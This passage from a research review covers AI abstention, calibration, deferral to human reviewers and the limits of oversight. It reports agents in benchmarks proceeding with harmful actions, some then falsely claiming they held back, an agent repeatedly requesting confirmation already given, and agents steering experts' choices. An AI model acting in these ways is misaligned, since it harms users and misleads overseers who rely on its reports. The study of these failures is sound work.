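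*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the credit for abstaining on each question. If a model gets only one of its five attempts at a question right, abstaining earns an extra 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If it gets all five right, abstaining loses a point. The adjustment still favours abstaining only when the chance of success is below 50%, so it strengthens the incentive without moving the threshold. That may be why the gain was small. The adjusted reward beat the fixed one on 17 of 31 sets of questions, and each result came from a single training run.

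### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also learn to give an honest probability and leave the decision to someone else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask for an answer and a confidence q, and use the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model scores 0.09 on average by stating 30% and −0.33 by stating 95%. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right scores p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

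The squared penalty matters because training with a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, could encourage deliberate errors. Under that penalty, the honest 30% answer would lose about 0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would lose nothing.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. In two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, the model was right 63.0% of the time, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. With the new reward, it was right 62.1% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

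On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning. That is still too large for a rule such as "answer only above 90%", but the model's confidence tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, even on new subjects (AUROC 0.68). Because the model states its confidence as a number, a firm could set a different threshold for each task without retraining it.

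### Questions that nobody could answer

People also ask questions that have no answer or that leave out details needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't include the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion as if it were a fact, or concern events after the model's training.

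The 20 models tested recognised that nearly all the questions in one set had no known answer, but several almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Training models to reason step by step made them more accurate but cut abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where these models often invented the missing detail.

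The reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain accordingly. *Knowing When to Quit* describes a small program that reads such signals from the model's internal state at each step, estimates the chance of a right answer, and stops the model when that chance is too low, so that a person or a stronger system can take over. On the hardest mathematics problems, this nearly doubled the accuracy of the answers the model still gave.

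Those AbstentionBench results are from mid-2025. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. One version of each question included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The shares of right and wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a point.

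| Model | Right, when possible | Wrong, when possible | Abstained, when a right answer was available | Abstained, when none was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |

Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as a mistake whenever the right answer was among the options. This is harsh, because a model that doesn't know an obscure finding should decline whatever the options are. Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered in the first version, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the 63% that Astra declined may have been questions it would often have got wrong.

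The results were less encouraging in the second version, where every option was wrong. Astra still chose an option in 26% of cases. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. AI models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the supposedly wrong options may have been defensible.

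### Agents that stop too late

A chatbot can at least warn the user by expressing doubt after it answers, but if an agent cancels a flight and then finds that the requested replacement doesn't exist, the user is stranded.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one version of the task, the agent should go ahead. The other has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between them at random scores at most 25%.

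The changes create eight kinds of situation. The table illustrates them with examples from the power grid and gives the average share of pairs that the 17 models passed.

| Situation | Example | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The request doesn't say which line to use | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out the northern line" could mean repair it or switch it off | 39% |
| Conflicting instructions | Raise the load, but keep it below its present level | 33% |
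| High stakes | The request would cut power to a hospital | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | The agent has no means of switching the line | 67% |
| Tool failure | The sensor that should confirm the line's state returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | One record lists the line as repaired and another as faulty | 28% |
| Risk that emerges during the work | A reading shows that the line is overheating | 55% |

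The first five are visible from the request or the list of tools, and the last three appear only once the agent has started. But this timing did not predict how hard they were to notice. Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a working tool and worst at noticing contradictions in their information.

The next table shows the results for 10 of the 17 models. Its last column counts only pairs in which the agent did the legitimate task correctly, to separate restraint from general skill.

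| Model | Pairs passed | Stopped correctly, where it could do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |

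On average, the models did 80.6% of the legitimate tasks and stopped in 59.1% of the cases where they should have. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Agents were no more careful when a task would change something, such as sending money, than when it only required a report.

In about 18% of the cases that called for stopping, the agent took no harmful action but didn't tell the user why it had stopped. In about 20% it went ahead. In 2.6%, or 115 cases, it went ahead and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Three tried to transfer $5 million in a simulation and failed only because the account lacked the money.

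Robots have a similar problem with questions about their surroundings. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, asked 50 people to write questions for a household robot, and 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked something the robot would need. In one of the paper's examples, an elderly person asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and a robot that has never been in the bathroom replies that it is dry.

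They then wrote 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer and gave them to vision-language models (models that process images as well as text) with video of the rooms. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.79% of them, while people declined 91.17%. The gap was small for questions about information the video couldn't contain, such as who had put a vase on a table (86% against 99%), but large for ambiguous references, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with several (4% against 89%). These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

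### Checks outside the model

A developer can also have a separate program check each action before it runs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested such a checkpoint with seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel administration and computer operations. Something was missing in all but 24 tasks, where the user had supplied everything, including explicit permission.

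Their checkpoint runs three tests whenever the agent tries to use a tool. It first checks for missing required details, such as the employee's identity for a bonus payment. It then tries up to five times to confirm the current state of the system. Finally, a second model, which sees the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, judges whether the user has approved the action. If a test fails, the checkpoint blocks the action and reports what is missing.

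The researchers compared this with giving the agent no policy and with describing the policy in its prompt. In the table, the first figure is the share of hazardous actions blocked and the second is the share of authorised tasks completed.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Enforced checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
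| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 authorised tasks and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The effect of the prompt varied so much between models that a firm would have to test it on each one. The checkpoint gave similar results for all seven models. It blocked about 90% of hazardous actions, and the researchers attribute most of the rest to the agent declining without trying a tool, so the checkpoint never ran.

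There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one changes the second figure by about 4 percentage points, and small differences in that figure mean little. The researchers also designed the checkpoint and the tasks around the same three kinds of gap. The test therefore shows that the checkpoint catches those gaps, but not how many real hazards fall outside them.

A checkpoint also works when the model has no doubts. If an engineer had to approve every increase in load, they might mention the unrecorded warning, but they would also receive every routine request.

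### General capability or targeted training?

There is some evidence that abstention improves as models become more capable. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, successive Claude models got 13 percentage points better at stopping and successive Gemini models 22 points better. The two best agents overall were also among the most capable ones tested.

However, the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at doing tasks and worse at stopping. Across all 17 models, an agent that could do a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop in the altered version (an average correlation of −0.10). GPT-5 declined 22% of the robot questions it should have declined, fewer than the older GPT-4o (32%) and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (27%).

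Small models can also do well after training aimed at abstention. Pan and colleagues' model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 and two other leading commercial models at recognising questions with no known answer. In *EARS* (2026), Xie, Lu and colleagues trained specialised agents in the e-commerce company Shopify's business assistant to decline requests they couldn't handle and report the reason to the coordinating agent. The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Only 476 of the 4,000 test requests called for abstention, so the training either corrected the responses to most of those or also improved the ordinary answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to decline and then identify what information is missing.

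Targeted training does not always carry over to new situations. A model trained with R-Tuning learned to refuse arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues trained models on their robot questions, the models learned to react to the wording instead of checking the video.

The evidence points to targeted training as the main cause of improvement, though general capability may also have contributed. Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their training to show whether Claude and Gemini improved because they became more capable or because the companies trained them to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra come from the same company but have abstention rates of 0% and 63% respectively, which suggests that the developer's choices matter a great deal.

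In the three situations that arise during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown the agent the problem. Most were therefore not knowledge-gap failures in the strict sense, because the agent had the information and went ahead anyway. Capability limits what a model can notice, since an agent must understand two records to see that they conflict, but this was usually not the cause of the failure.

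## Which cases should go to a person when reviewers are few?

When a model abstains, someone else usually has to decide. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, as if that person were equally good at every case. But reviewers do better on some cases than on others, and there may be too few of them to take every case the model declines. The cases the model is least sure about are therefore not always the best use of a reviewer's time.

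### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer*, in which the decision to send a case to a person depends partly on how well that person is likely to do. In one of their examples, a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. A confidence threshold would send the doubtful ones to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, it may be better for the program to decide. If the doctor knows some other illness well, the program should send cases of that illness more readily. Learning to defer reduces to an ordinary confidence threshold when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

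Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule for a system in which every error counts equally:

defer if the person's chance of being right ≥ the model's chance of being right

The table applies the rule to three invented cases.

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Gain from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
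| A | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| B | 70% | 95% | +25 points |
| C | 90% | 97% | +7 points |

A confidence threshold would send case A to the person first, and the review would make the result slightly worse. The deferral rule would send B and C to the person, and if there is time for only one, it should be B.

To train a model to do this, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to its list of possible answers. The model divides 100% among the answers, and training minimises:

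loss = −ln(share on the right answer) − ln(share on "defer")

The second term counts only if the person got that example right, so training raises the share on "defer" for the kinds of case that people handle well. With enough data, the shares in case B settle at 36% for the model's best answer and 49% for "defer", the same ratio as 70% to 95%. The model defers because the share on "defer" is larger. Later work, such as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), builds on this loss.

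Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They simulated a typical person from the answers that about fifty crowd workers had given for each photograph. The simulated person was right 95.2% of the time.

| Method | Pictures the model kept | Model's accuracy on those | Accuracy of model and person together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare separate confidence estimates for model and person | 79% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
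| Learning to defer | 52% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

Comparing separate confidence estimates did no better than having the person label every picture, but it sent the person only 21% of them. Learning to defer did better than either the person or the model alone, but it sent the person 48%. Some of its advantage therefore came from using more than twice as much human labour, which a firm with few reviewers may not have.

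The rule also depends on knowing where the person does better, which is hardest to learn when the person has information that the model lacks. If a power grid supervisor has heard an engineer's unrecorded warning about a line, the supervisor should decide whether to raise the load on that line. But the grid agent sees an ordinary request, and a system could learn to defer it only if past records showed that supervisors handled such requests better than the agent did. If warnings are rare, the records may contain no example.

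### Adding up the machine's work and the reviewers' work

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from the data company Scale AI, propose judging an agent together with the people who check it. When a program accepts some finished work and escalates the rest:

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted work + share escalated × reviewers' success rate

They applied this to 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen agents each gave a verdict and a confidence for every question. The researchers used half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold for each agent, and the other half to check, with 95% statistical confidence, whether the agent and reviewers together would reach 76% reliability. The table's success rates on accepted work are calculated from the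 published results.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Discrimination of its stated confidence (AUROC) | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Share of cases escalated | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Success rate of accepted work | 84% | 78% |
| Reliability with reviewers | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target | 68% | 81% |

The two agents were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work because its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Accuracy and discrimination were nearly unrelated across the 16 agents (a correlation of −0.12), so a hospital could not use a ranking by accuracy to find the agent that needs the least checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, and it could meet the target only if every case went to a person.

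The reliability figures assume that reviewers settle 90% of escalated cases correctly, which the researchers did not measure. They note that reviewers' success may depend on the threshold, because escalated cases "may be systematically more difficult". Suppose clinicians get 95% of easy cases right and 70% of hard ones. They would get 90% right in a random sample where a fifth of the cases are hard. If the threshold works well and three fifths of the escalated cases are hard, the same clinicians would get only 80% right. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target, but GPT-5.4 would narrowly miss it. Anyone who tests reviewers on ordinary cases will therefore probably overestimate how much they add, even before allowing for fatigue.

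The test also covers only finished work, which a person can still correct. If an agent's actions take effect as it works, the decision whether to escalate has to come before each action, and it changes what the agent does next. Chatrath and colleagues describe how to evaluate such a system but have not yet evaluated one.

### When errors are rare

At 76% reliability, reviewers would see plenty of errors. Most agents' individual actions go wrong much less often, which makes errors harder to find. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 actions are faulty, and that a detector catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It raises this many flags:

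1,000 × 90% + 999,000 × 1% = 900 + 9,990 = 10,890

Only about 8% of the flagged actions are faulty. Sound actions outnumber faulty ones 999 to 1, so even a good detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about ten false alarms for every faulty action.

If reviewers can handle only 2,000 actions, the result depends on how they choose which ones to review. The last column is based on the assumption that reviewers recognise 80% of the faulty actions they see.

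| Actions reviewed | Faulty actions seen | Faulty actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random from all actions | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 2,000 at random from the flags | 165 | 132 |
| 2,000 with the highest scores | about 720 | about 580 |
| All 10,890 flags | 900 | 720 |

Reviewing flags in order of arrival would be like picking them at random, and reviewers would see 165 of the 1,000 faulty actions. Reviewing the highest scores first raises that to about 720, assuming that the scores of sound and faulty actions follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.995. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained to find invented names and citations reached about 0.87 on long answers. With that AUROC and the same bell curves, the 2,000 highest scores would include fewer than 100 faulty actions.

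If the agents take a million actions every day, 8,890 flags are left over each evening. After five days, the backlog would take reviewers another 22 days to clear. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says to expect failures in which oversight of AI agents becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. A firm in this position has to raise the threshold, hire reviewers or slow the agents down, because otherwise which errors go unchecked will depend on the length of the queue.

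The chance of an error is also not enough to rank the queue. A better measure is:

value of a review = chance of a fault × chance that the reviewer spots it × harm prevented

Suppose a reviewer can check either an email with a 50% chance of containing a mistake that would cost $100 or a change to the power grid with a 2% chance of causing $1 million of damage. If the reviewer spots 80% of faults, checking the email saves $40 on average and checking the grid change saves $16,000. A queue sorted only by the chance of a fault would put the email first. An agent that misjudges a situation may also misjudge how much damage it could do, so it is safer to estimate the damage from the type of action than from the agent's own opinion.

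### Matching cases to reviewers

Fraud departments have long had this problem, because nearly all the transactions they monitor are honest. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) used a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. When the alert program was set to flag 5% of honest applications, about 11% of all the applications it flagged were fraudulent. That share fell to about 6% when it was set to flag 15% of honest applications.

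Their system, DeCCaF, decides who should handle each alert in three steps:

1. One program estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent.
2. Another program, trained on the analysts' past decisions, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly.
3. A solver distributes a batch of alerts so that the expected cost of errors is as low as possible and nobody gets more alerts than they have time for.

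The third step matters because the best choice for each case alone may not be possible for all of them. Suppose two analysts each have time for one alert, with these chances of judging it correctly:

| | Alert 1 | Alert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst B | 90% | 60% |

Analyst A is better than B at both alerts but can take only one. If A takes alert 1, where A is most accurate, B gets alert 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. If A takes alert 2 instead, B gets alert 1, and the expected number is 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

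In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It needs only one past decision per application, whereas earlier methods for teams assumed that every analyst had judged every training example. The firm enters the analysts' capacity when it assigns the alerts, so capacity can change from day to day. However, each analyst and the program that decides automatically received about a tenth of the alerts in the tests. The results therefore show the benefit of sending each alert to the right person, but not how few reviews a bank could manage with. Real analysts' errors may also be less predictable than simulated ones.

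Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together, so that a model of limited capacity can neglect cases that people handle well and do better on the rest. Alves and colleagues object that such a model would be worst at the cases it had learned to pass to people. If half the reviewers were off sick, the model would have to decide those cases itself. This is a good reason for a company with few reviewers to train the model on every kind of case, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate.

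### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A system that learned from each reviewer's answer might need to ask less often over time, so the same number of reviewers could supervise more work. The danger is that it stops asking too soon and makes a mistake it can't recover from, which it can't learn to avoid by trial and error as it can with ordinary mistakes.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that keeps a list of possible worlds. Each world is a complete account of how observations and rewards follow from actions, and its weight depends on how well it has predicted events so far. An agent that is 95% pessimistic adds worlds to a set, heaviest first, until their weights total more than 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across that set. The agent can also ask a mentor, either a person or a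 program known to be safe, to choose an action for it. It tends to ask when following the mentor looks much better than its own worst case, and it always asks when its best plan might earn nothing.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. The designers don't need to know what the event is.

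The proof of the last result uses an imaginary world that behaves exactly like the real one until the disaster happens and then gives no reward ever again. While the disaster has not happened, no observation can count against this world, so it keeps its weight relative to the true one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep it under consideration, causing the disaster has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else or ask the mentor. The bound is:

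chance that the agent causes the disaster ≤ (1 − pessimism) ÷ starting weight of the imaginary world

If that world starts with a weight of one in a million, reducing the chance to 1% requires a pessimism of 99.999999%. Having the mentor make all the decisions for a period could raise the effective starting weight and so reduce the pessimism needed.

The result applies to events that the agent can distinguish from its own record of actions and observations. If the agent has raised the load on a power line a hundred times, it has a precedent for doing so again, and the engineer's spoken warning is not in its record. It would ask for help only if it were pessimistic enough to suspect that a routine action could be fatal this time. An agent that pessimistic would ask about nearly everything.

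### Asking rarely without disaster

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a simpler problem and can say how fast the questions may decrease. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Its overall chance of avoiding disaster is the product of its chances at each step. The total extra risk over all steps has to shrink as the number of steps grows, whereas ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrinks.

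They also assume *local generalisation*, meaning that if an action is right in one situation, it is almost as safe in a very similar one. Their first theorem shows that, despite this assumption, if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls towards zero, then in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a disaster, even if the mentor never would.

A numerical version shows why. Suppose an agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. The possible situations fall into 10,000 equal sections, in each of which one of two actions is completely safe, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. The agent has asked about at most 1,000 sections, so in the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Because each section is narrow, local generalisation keeps the average risk of a wrong action down to 1 in 40,000.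 But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding disaster is:

(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 0.001%

The second theorem covers cases in which the mentor's answers carry over. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary way, the extra risk and the share of questions can both fall towards zero. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take.

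The speed depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees after T steps are:

extra risk ≈ T^(−1/(2n + 1))

share of steps with a question ≈ T^(−1/(4n + 2))

If one measurement describes each situation, then over a million steps the extra risk is at most about 1% and the agent asks on at most about 10% of steps. With ten measurements, these limits rise to about 52% and 72%, and halving the 72% would take about four trillion times as many steps. The algorithm may do better than these limits in practice. But a language model represents each token with thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is of no practical use unless only a few of them matter for safety.

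### Do the assumptions hold for today's agents?

| Assumption | Needed by | Does it hold today? |
|---|---|---|
| A mentor who avoids disaster answers before the agent acts | Both | Sometimes. An approval step provides this, but many users turn it off, and people miss some errors |
| The mentor's choices depend only on what the agent can see | Both | Often not. A supervisor may know things that are not in any record |
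| The mentor follows one fixed policy | Plaut and colleagues | Rarely. Reviewers differ and change their minds |
| The policy belongs to a known class that the agent can learn | Plaut and colleagues | Plausible for a narrow task such as checking payments, but unknown for open-ended work |
| Similar situations have similar safe actions | Plaut and colleagues | Not if the decisive fact is missing from the agent's data |
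| The true world is on the agent's list | Cohen and Hutter | Language models keep no such list, and a list broad enough to be sure of including it would be impossible to compute with |
| The agent learns from every answer | Both | Usually only through saved notes, because the model itself stays the same until its developer retrains it |

Even if all of these held, Cohen and Hutter do not say how long their agent will take to become competent or stop asking questions. Plaut and colleagues give rates, but they compare the agent with a mentor facing the same situations. An agent that had steered a power grid into a state the mentor would never have allowed could count as safe if it then did as well as the mentor would from there. They leave open whether an agent could also earn high rewards while asking few questions when its actions permanently change what comes next.

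The theorems therefore don't justify letting an agent ask fewer questions just because it has gone a long time without an accident. The best candidates for fewer questions are narrow, repetitive tasks where the agent's records contain everything the reviewer uses.

Reviewers could also check some actions at random, an idea suggested by the random questions in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm. Random checks don't depend on the agent's uncertainty, so they can expose confident errors that no detector flags. But when errors are rare, finding one this way takes many reviews. In the example of a million actions, if reviewers used 200 of their 2,000 reviews for random checks, they would miss about 15 of the 720 faulty actions they would otherwise see. The random checks would find about one faulty action in every five rounds of 200.

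## Do people catch the errors that reach them?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise 80% or 90% of the errors they see, but few researchers have measured the real rate for AI agents' work. In one direct test, programmers fixed 39% of the defects that researchers had hidden in an agent's code. Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a system that was right.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

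The EU's AI Act warns overseers about automation bias, or over-reliance on machines, which became a research subject in aviation. In flight simulators, even professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automated system had missed, and some followed faulty prompts without cross-checking them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives an error rate of around 55% for scenarios in which the pilots had the information to catch the error. Failures from gaps in a model's knowledge resemble the problems the automated system missed, because nothing prompts the person to look.

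A wrong answer can also mislead someone who would otherwise have been right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

Some of this trust is reasonable, since checking a system that is right 99 times in 100 takes a lot of time for each error found. But people base how much they check on the system's past success, which does little to help them recognise the rare error. Zhou and colleagues found that newer models' wrong answers look like sensible attempts, which makes errors even harder to notice.

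### Hidden defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made it fail the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

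Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. The share varied a great deal:

| Group of silent defects | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| All | 39% |
| Participants who were beginners in Python | 17% |
| Intermediate | 39% |
| Advanced | 57% |
| Task with the hardest defect | 8% |
| Task with the easiest defect | 75% |
| First three tasks | 28% |
| Last three tasks | 51% |

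Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents did not. Participants improved in the last three tasks, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. The improvement may reflect that feedback or practice.

Participants were no less confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. If only the approvals they doubted had gone to a second reviewer, that reviewer would have seen at most 9 of the 43 defects. Time was a better indicator of whether they had missed a defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although part of the difference may be time spent on the repair.

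A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the effect fades.

The participants were 19 to 35 years old, mostly of intermediate skill, and working on unfamiliar code in a laboratory. Professionals reviewing their own company's software might do better. But if the 39% applied to the earlier example, in which an uncertainty estimate sends 5,000 errors to reviewers, the reviewers would catch about 2,000 instead of 4,000.

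### When a reviewer makes the result worse

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

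A reviewer's effect on accuracy has two parts:

change in accuracy = share wrong × share of those corrected − share right × share of those wrongly overruled

Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer who corrects 4 of the 10 errors but wrongly overrules 6 of the 90 right answers leaves 88 right. If the system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who still corrects 40% of the errors adds only 0.4 percentage points to accuracy, and wrongly overruling just 1% of the right answers subtracts about 1 point. This is a reason to have a reviewer's objection trigger a second look instead of replacing the system's answer.

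The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. AI systems now outperform people on many more tasks, so on this evidence, giving a person the final say would lower accuracy more often. The average also doesn't separate out the cases that matter most for knowledge gaps, where the person knows something the system doesn't.

### Experts who adopt the agent's view

A reviewer is most useful as an independent check. In *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Judgment Calls* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of Anthropic tested how independent experts remain when they work with AI agents. According to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, they recruited 61 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data. Fifty used Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

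The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. To do this, they made four choices, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and give it up if the evidence contradicted it.

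The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when about 50% would be expected if the agent had no influence. The rate ranged from 81% to 92% across the four choices, according to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Forming an opinion first gave limited protection. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it 60% of the time when the agent's option differed from theirs, and 6% when it matched.

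Most of them did not report the influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one explanation, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended this, against 36% when it favoured the alternative. The analysts had a threshold for how much the programme had to raise productivity, so the calculated result limited what they could recommend. The agent's earlier suggestions could still have affected that calculation.

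Both options were defensible, so the trial measured how much the agents influenced analysts, not whether analysts missed errors. The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences and used only one task, so agents may influence people less in everyday use. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of the 11 without one, but those who worked alone had less experience on average.

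The result still matters for knowledge-gap failures. If an agent preferred one measure because it didn't know the farms had changed how they recorded their costs, it could argue for that measure just as fluently. An analyst who adopted the agent's argument would repeat its mistake, much as a second AI model with the same knowledge gap would.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers in US federal courts have long had to make a reasonable inquiry into a filing's legal claims before signing it. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has since kept a public database of court decisions that deal with such invented material. By the end of 2025, it listed more than 500 decisions.

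The database contains only cases in which a judge commented on the problem. It leaves out filings in which everyone missed the invented case and those in which a lawyer removed it before filing, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it. But an invented case is among the easiest errors to detect, because anyone with access to a legal database can search for it. These lawyers had the means and a duty to check, and their reputations were at stake. A program could run this search on every citation before filing, leaving the lawyer to judge whether the real cases support the argument.

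### Checkpoints that worked

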